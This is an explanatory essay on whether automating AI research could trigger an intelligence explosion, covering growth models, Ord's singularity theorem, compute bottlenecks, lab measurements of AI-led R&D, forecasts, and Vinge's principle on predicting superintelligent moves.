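Cunningham and colleagues conclude that Good was wrong to write that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Each machine could improve on the last while the next improvement became harder by an even larger factor. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same condition, r > 1, but calls the model highly simplistic.

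### Ten times the speed in seventeen months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through an example. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Bengio, a co-author, had suggested a decade earlier that growing complexity might be a barrier to any explosion.

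Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth about two weeks. Nine doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is 512 times better on this measure, and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Progress that took a year at the original pace would take about five weeks.

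If the doublings continued forever, they would take a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Infinitely many doublings would then occur in the roughly seven weeks after the ninth, so the model must break down before those weeks end. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the example.

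The table shows what happens with other values of λ and β if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling takes | Tenfold speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 24% less time than the last | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 13% less time than the last | About 32 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Slightly more time than the last | Never |
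| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 24% more time than the last | Never |

In the first row, r and p are almost equal, but only because β is close to 1. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but nearly doubles the time to reach tenfold speed.

The λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 or less and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. But past data may not support changing λ alone. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, argue that the best evidence concerns the ratio r, so anyone who assumes a lower λ should usually assume a lower β as well. That favours the second row over the third and fourth, and makes the direction of the result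 more robust than the figure of 17 months.

The timing also depends on the starting pace, which the example assumes is about the present speed of research. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the paper that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. If full automation came suddenly, the first doubling might take much less than 4.5 months, and every later doubling would be shorter in the same proportion.

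The value of r is unlikely to stay constant. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has a ceiling, and they subtract a fixed amount from r at every doubling so that it reaches zero there. If r starts at 1.39, it falls below 1 after a little over a quarter of the doublings available before the ceiling. Progress then slows, though for a while it is still much faster than it was at the start. They acknowledge that this straight-line decline is a very specific assumption, which could be too aggressive or too conservative. In any model with a ceiling, r must eventually fall below 1, so an r above 1 today can't show how far the acceleration would go.

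### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Even without a ceiling, accelerating growth need not reach infinity in finite time. Ord shows that the infinity in the standard model depends on the assumption that the rate of progress follows a power of A, such as A^1.39. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A), and calculates how long A would take to grow without limit. At level A, a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If this integral is finite, the curve has a singularity, which here means only that A exceeds every finite level by a definite date.

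When f(A) is A² and A starts at 2, the integral is one half, so A becomes infinite after half a unit of time. When f(A) is A × log(A), the integral is infinite, so A remains finite at all times. Growth is still much faster than exponential, because the percentage growth rate, log(A), keeps rising.

If the rate of progress is proportional to a power of A above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A), the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These times also approach zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

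Ord suggests that A × log(A) might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because they learn from one another's work. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to log(A), the group's output is proportional to A × log(A). Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But few functions produce growth that is faster than exponential but stops short of a singularity, and a little duplicated work or a gradual shortage of ideas would move growth out of this range. Ord says that if this were his whole argument, it would be little more than an interesting footnote.

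It does, however, correct the natural mistake of reading any rise in a growth rate as a sign of a coming singularity. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the standard model, this pattern would point to a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite.

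### The time between generations

Ord's more important objection is that the standard equation leaves out delay. It assumes that every gain in software immediately speeds up the research that produces the next gain. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Feedback between a loudspeaker and a microphone also grows in steps, but those steps can be so short that a smooth curve describes them well, whereas one generation of AI can take months or years.

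Suppose each generation adds A² to A, and A starts at 2. The first generation adds 4, the second adds 36 and the third adds 1,764, so the sequence is:

2, 6, 42, 1,806, …

The next term is above three million. Yet every term is finite, because each step adds a finite amount to a finite number. If each generation takes the same length of time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so A is finite on every date. A also stays finite under any other rule, however steep, and when generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. By contrast, under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity halfway through the first generation.

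A falling doubling time can hide this difference. If each generation in the sequence takes three months, the average doubling time falls from about eight weeks in the first generation to about eight days in the fourth, and it keeps falling towards zero. An observer who tracked only doubling times might conclude that the sequence would soon reach infinity, even though each generation still took three months.

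Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves what he calls the singularity theorem. A reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times, added together forever, have a finite sum. The name refers to Zeno of Elea, whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains in A, added together forever, grow past every limit.

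If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so their total gain is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many generations. If the generation times have a finite sum but the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before then.

Easily meeting one condition can't compensate for narrowly failing the other. Suppose generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the generation, and every generation multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 2, A becomes 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the generation times add up to infinity. Now suppose generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and generation n adds only 1/n to A. Over the first 12,000 generations, A gains less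 than 10. But A still grows without limit, and all the generations together take only about 100 times as long as the first, so this slow process does have a singularity.

In practice, the process without the singularity is far more explosive. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the next few years of progress might be. It is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a forecast of infinite growth, especially the crucial one that the loop can keep getting faster without limit.

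The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985, in a model that is essentially the speed explosion, with doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. The model passes Ord's test because the generation time halves, even though progress comes in separate steps.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the series can end in finite time even if the speed-up is not exponential. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes 2 years, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth is only n times as fast, the series never ends, although 83 generations take about 10 years and more than 12,000 take about 20. Solomonoff's model also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work, which has not been true of chips.

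### A floor on training time

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, within seconds, but he expects the gains from this loop to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better first stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops by a large factor, but each would still have some minimum length.

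If the generation time reaches a floor and each generation improves A by a fixed proportion, growth becomes exponential. In Ord's description of how an explosion might then unfold, progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time stops falling, growth continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate, until A approaches a ceiling and levels off. The standard model might fit the middle period well but not the periods before and after it.

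The floor matters for Chan and colleagues' example because they say a leading training run takes three months or more. From the third doubling onwards, software quality would double in less time than that. Suppose gains fed back only once every three months, and each generation improved at the fixed rate the original equation gives for its starting level. After 15 months the software would be about 9 times better, compared with about 54 times in the smooth model. After 21 months, two months after the smooth model had reached infinity, it would be about 40 times better. Growth would still accelerate, but large gains would come much later and growth would not become infinite at any particular date.

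Developers could also make training faster. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, points out that doubling training efficiency lets a developer train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Under the note's middle estimates, software must double about five times for the pace of software research to double. A sixth doubling, used to shorten training runs, lets retraining keep up with that pace. The need to retrain therefore slows the acceleration but does not stop it. In Chan and colleagues' example, the same adjustment delays tenfold speed from 17 months to about 23.

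The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Forethought ran a simple simulation that starts with software progress about ten times faster than in 2025 and a training run of 100 days. Software took about 16 months to reach infinity with retraining and 5 months without it. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are much shorter by then or developers find large gains that do not require training a new model.

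These calculations assume that training runs can keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts. Halving the computing power that a run needs will not halve its length if the work can't be spread across enough chips. The two analyses are compatible over a limited range. Cutting a run from three months to three days might be possible, and would allow a long period of acceleration, even if cutting it to three seconds is not.

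A minimum generation time also offers little reassurance. With a minimum of one month and a 50% improvement per generation, A would still grow about 130-fold a year. Ord adds that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

The argument also implies that no finite set of measurements can prove whether growth will lead to a singularity, because that depends on the whole future path of the generation times and gains. Ord still counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against. He suggests that companies also report their generation times, because these show whether the loop is getting faster.

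### More researchers or better ones?

The standard model counts automated researchers, so it doesn't need to define intelligence, and none of the researchers has to become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. But a lower bound on research labour is not a prediction of superintelligence, and Ord says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

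Chan and colleagues face this gap when they justify making E proportional to A. The step is straightforward if software improves only by needing less compute to run, since the same computers can then run more copies. If it improves by needing less compute to train, developers get more capable researchers, and the effect on E depends on how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour still rises in proportion to A, and call this potentially questionable. With their values of λ and β, acceleration requires each 1% gain in A to add more than about 0.72% to effective research labour. The true figure could be below 0.72%, but it could also be well above 1%, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

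Efficiency could accelerate while capability stalls. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would happen if models approached a hard ceiling on capability, because further efficiency gains would then add less and less capability. Ord suggests that such a ceiling could arise because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not produce good judgement in fields where answers can't be checked this way.

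Some measures of capability can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a system's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, and becomes infinite when the success rate reaches 100%. Ord thinks the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

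Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds the distinction into the growth model. He objects that the standard version implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and extra work on one cannot make up for too little on another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on them.

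Tadepalli derives separate versions of r for efficiency and capability, and proves that an explosion requires both to be above 1. The lower of the two determines long-run growth. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever more quickly, but progress is still limited by the tasks left to people. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so AI replaces people without adding to the supply of researchers.

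This also refines Thorstad's point that if a tenth of the work never speeds up, the whole process is limited to ten times its original speed. If AI later learns to do nine-tenths of that remainder, the limit rises to a hundred times. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does all of the research, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough. Within a single task, however, he treats doing the work outstandingly well as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. It therefore remains an open question whether many adequate attempts at a task can replace one brilliant one.

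## What does the evidence say about whether an explosion could happen?

In the growth model, full automation makes progress accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Fully automated research doesn't exist yet, so researchers estimate r from past improvements in AI and other technologies. Most estimates that consider only research effort are above 1, but most fall below 1 if research also needs ever more computing power.

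### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared research effort with progress in fields such as computer chips, farming and drug development, and found that keeping up the same rate of progress came to require far more effort. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites comes from their work.

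This means that β is above 0, but r may still be above 1. While a technology improves steadily, r is the number of times it doubles for each doubling of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. On this measure, r was about 5.

If chips had done all the research on chips, and the amount of research had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, the model would have predicted an explosion. But people did the research, and their numbers grew slowly, so the history of chips is weak evidence against an explosion in AI. It is also weak evidence for one, because r depends heavily on what is measured. It would be far lower if progress were measured by performance at chess or weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

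### Counting papers

Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for software in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year. They measured software, as the growth model does, by the computing power needed to reach a given standard.

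The central estimates of r for the three fields ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance that the true value for language models lies between 1.07 and 3.21 (the 90% credible interval). The intervals for the other two fields started at 0.73 and 0.38. These results favour an r above 1, but a lower value is still quite plausible.

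Chess programs have Elo ratings going back decades, but Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each of these fields and had to assume it was constant. This helps explain the implausible λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill's work. Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from a steady trend, but they can learn very little about either number, since a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 fit the trend as well as 1.4 and 1.0. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic but hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

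The ratio could also be wrong because paper counts miss ideas from neighbouring fields, such as computer vision, which contributed a good deal to language models. If research in those fields grew more slowly, total research effort grew more slowly than the counts suggest, and the true r is higher.

Growth in computing power probably biases the estimates upwards. Software and hardware improved together, so some apparent software gains may have been possible only on bigger machines. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the first stage of training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scales, but only about 1.5 times as efficient at small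 scales.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is software quality and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. In this case, a software explosion would stop once A reached T. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large machines only because they expected to have them. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for and found other improvements.

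### Millions of researchers sharing the same chips

Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, a developer would have the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text such as short words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as a day's work. Dividing the daily capacity by this average gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

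The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research instead of serving customers.

Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Suppose a company with 2,000 human researchers gained 20 million automated ones but no extra chips for experiments. Each would have about a ten-thousandth of the computing power that a human researcher has now. Much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about whether better ideas and smaller experiments could make up for the shortage.

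Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that accounts for computing power. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. They weighted computing at two-thirds and labour at one-third, based on how OpenAI divided its research budget, and estimated r at about 0.96.

That is the return to adding staff and chips together. If the number of chips stays fixed, only labour, which makes up a third of the input, can grow, so the return is a third as large. The same correction lowers the estimates based on paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.63, well below the threshold.

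The correction assumes that 1% more labour always adds a third of a per cent to research input, however scarce chips become. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace chips. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

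If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and the condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research input however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

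Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing and researchers are good substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58. But the companies' largest models were also growing. If a useful experiment has to grow with those models, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this kind instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

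The data are too poor to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This means assuming that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the second result badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

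Better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, provided the experiments can stay the same size. If they have to keep up with the largest models, the gain cancels out, because the same software also increases the effective size of those models. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this method can go.

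Even a real bottleneck could allow a very large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster. This limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing start with equal weight, a σ of 0.5 allows only a doubling.

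### Data and slow experiments

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly compensated by training models on problems with checkable answers. This method suits AI research, where an agent can change a training program and measure the effect, but is less suited to biology, where experiments are slow and expensive.

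AI might therefore become much better at AI research without improving as much at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Even a narrow acceleration could be brief. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Further progress would then depend on parts of the work with more room for improvement.

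Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much the months needed for each training run would slow an intelligence explosion.

### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried to measure how much of its own research and development AI carries out, and published the results in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's contribution on a scale from none to full autonomy.

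In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. AI collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The company's own models produced these ratings, which measure a share of the work rather than the speed of research. If 26% of working time disappeared and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, but AI also speeds up parts of the other work. The rise within six months is more striking than the level. If it continues, the tasks that still need people will soon matter most for the speed of research.

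OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, reports that by mid-August its researchers' agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Much of this use was for writing code, giving technical help and monitoring training runs, and very little was for high-level planning. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

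OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures of automation, because limited computing power and the tasks hardest to automate will slow it. In August, new security rules cut the chips allocated to one kind of training on its strongest models by 59% within a week. Researchers moved other work onto most of the freed chips, which suggests they already had more experiments in mind than they could run.

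METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and timed them to find out how long each task takes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took people about eight hours. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours.

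In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon of public models had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about six months of full-time work by mid-2028. This agrees with a tentative forecast by Chan and colleagues that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by then.

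The time horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles faster. But developers also spent much more on computing over the same period, so the trend can't show whether better software alone could sustain the acceleration.

### Does faster work mean faster progress?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer at the company rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the increase was more than 45-fold, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

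The increase in useful research is much smaller. METR (2026) suggested several reasons in a July note. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, and much of the extra code may have little value, since nobody would have written it without AI.

Surveys give lower figures. In May, METR (2026) published a survey asking technical workers how much more value they produced because of AI tools, and they reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported a gain of about four times. Such self-reports may be too high. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, AI tools made experienced software developers slower.

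Even if researchers were four times as productive, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because they would have no more chips than before. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and puts the required gain at around fivefold. METR guessed about 3.5-fold. If labour makes up a third of research input, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the required gain is eightfold. So a fourfold gain could mean anything from a small acceleration to more than a doubling of the pace, depending on how much chips limit research.

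Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Based on past models, gaining one point on the index requires software that is about 15% more efficient. They assume r is about 1, because software efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year. At that value, making software 15% more efficient takes about 15% more research effort. The acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

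Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI did not raise researchers' productivity at that time but had quadrupled it by 2026, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the effect of each point appears to be growing.

This conclusion could easily change. The 9% is an average, and if the whole gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 17%. The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and at tenfold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%. But research input may also be growing faster than assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents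 rose a hundredfold in six months. If the productivity gain is twofold instead of fourfold, each point added only about 4%, which is below either threshold.

### Forecasters and sceptics

Expert opinion is divided. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build its successor without accelerating progress. The 2025 forecasters also made their estimates before the sharp rise in automation the following year.

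The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They reason that organisations need time to develop products from a new method and to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument is mainly about AI's effects on the world, so it could be right even if an explosion took place inside a few companies.

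If AI can master fields such as medicine, law or business only with data from real use, that would count against a broad explosion, because developers could improve their models in those fields only as fast as customers adopted them. Nobody knows how far skills that AI learns from mathematics and code can replace such data.

*State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, interprets rising benchmark scores differently from those who expect an explosion. It argues that AI is becoming reliable at many things it could once do only occasionally, and that software engineering will remain subject to largely the same constraints. This is a fair warning against treating every benchmark gain as a rise in general intelligence, but AI would also need to become reliable at many tasks to take over research from people.

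### Measurements that could change minds

Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that randomly varies how many chips researchers can use. If researchers with few chips found nearly as many improvements as those with many, that would be good evidence against the view that a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion. If progress fell in proportion to the chips, the case for a software intelligence explosion would be much weaker. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a few companies can afford to do this at full scale.

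As an easier substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and agents, and how fast software efficiency has grown since 2024. These figures would show whether r is close to 1 and whether each new model adds more to research than the threshold requires.

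Thorstad doubts that fast growth can last, so he would need to see r stay above 1 through many doublings of software quality, rather than reach a high value in a single year. The evidence would be stronger if the supply of chips grew slowly during that time. Those who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look for a model that became much better at medicine or business before anyone had used it in those fields.

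## Why can a weaker mind not predict a stronger one's moves?

The usual reason for believing that people could not foresee a superintelligence's actions is Vinge's principle, which holds that a person cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in the domain where it is smarter.

Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. In the passage that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, he recalls that he never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can portray a mind that is merely faster by spending a month on a remark that the character makes in an instant, but can't give the character an idea that the author is unable to think of.

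### Copying Deep Blue

The standard argument for the principle uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well as it does by making the move it would make in your position. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves.

People cheat at chess by looking up the move that an engine (a chess-playing program) would make. They gain the engine's strength without understanding why the move is good. A player who could predict the engine's moves unaided would play just as well. According to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), the website Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

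Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to predictors without help from a machine. Within those limits, programmers who build a superhuman chess program cannot predict exactly where it will move, although they still know that it will try to win. Likewise, an AI that designs a more capable successor would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would face this problem with the next, and people would face it with every generation.

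### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

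The proof assumes that the person must predict every decision in time to act on it, so it shows only that people will get some predictions wrong. Predicting most decisions does not require equal intelligence, because someone who matches a superintelligence on 99 decisions out of 100 may still be far behind it on the last. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) add that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves room for predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. They also ask how much predictability is sufficient.

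The definition of "smarter" matters because a system can be smarter overall without being better at every decision. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be far better than people in *virtually* all domains. Even the best chess player makes the same move as a beginner when there is only one legal way out of check. Many decisions have an obvious best answer, which a person can predict without being as smart as the machine. The principle that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one's moves applies to decisions where the machine's extra ability makes a difference. These may be a minority, but they are probably the ones people most want to predict.

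Someone could also predict a program perfectly by running it. A reader of Arbital's entry pointed out that a person could in principle work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. But if a program examines 100 million positions a second, a person checking one position a second would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its work. With a copy of the program on another computer, a person could know the move in advance. This is consistent with the principle, because that person could also play as well as Deep Blue. Predicting with a copy is easier in chess than elsewhere, because the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and in chess these are little more than the position and the time on the clock. A system that negotiates with people or runs experiments receives inputs that nobody has in advance.

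Being able to predict a decision also doesn't guarantee being able to make it. A spectator may know where a tennis champion will serve without being able to hit the serve. This difference hardly matters in chess, where anyone can move a piece, but it matters when someone predicts a result instead of an action. For example, a person could correctly predict that a superintelligence will find a cure for a disease without knowing how to find one.

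Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. His proof does not establish this impossibility, because an observer can be unsure which action comes next and still be sure that it will stay within certain limits. For example, someone who can't predict a chess program's next move can be certain that it will never move a bishop like a knight, because its code generates only legal moves. It may be impossible to set reliable limits for a superintelligence acting in the world, but that would need a separate argument.

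### Getting most of the moves right

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 57% of a strong program's moves. That is much better than blind guessing, which would get about 3% right in positions with 30 legal moves. But if each forecast has an independent 57% chance of being right, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is 0.57⁴⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. On average, the forecaster gets only 1.3 moves right before the first miss.

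| Accuracy per move | Average number right out of 40 | Chance of getting all 40 right |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 23 | About 2 in 10 billion |
| 90% | 36 | 1.5% |
| 98.3% | 39 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 40 | 96% |

In a real game, some moves are harder to predict than others. Obvious moves often come one after another, as when the players trade pieces, so short runs of correct forecasts will be more common than the calculation implies. But this variation makes predicting the whole game correctly even less likely. If 20 of the moves are certain and the forecaster has a 14% chance on each of the other 20, the average is still 57%, but the chance of getting them all right falls below one in 100 million billion.

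A commentator who sees each move before forecasting the next has a 57% chance of being right each time. But someone who has to forecast the whole game in advance does much worse, because after the first wrong forecast, the rest are about positions that never arise.

Copying the predicted moves would not work well at this accuracy either. A player who did so would depart from the program's choice about 17 times in 40 moves. Some of the substitutes would be just as good, but a single blunder can lose a game, so two players can agree on most moves and still differ greatly in strength.

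### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

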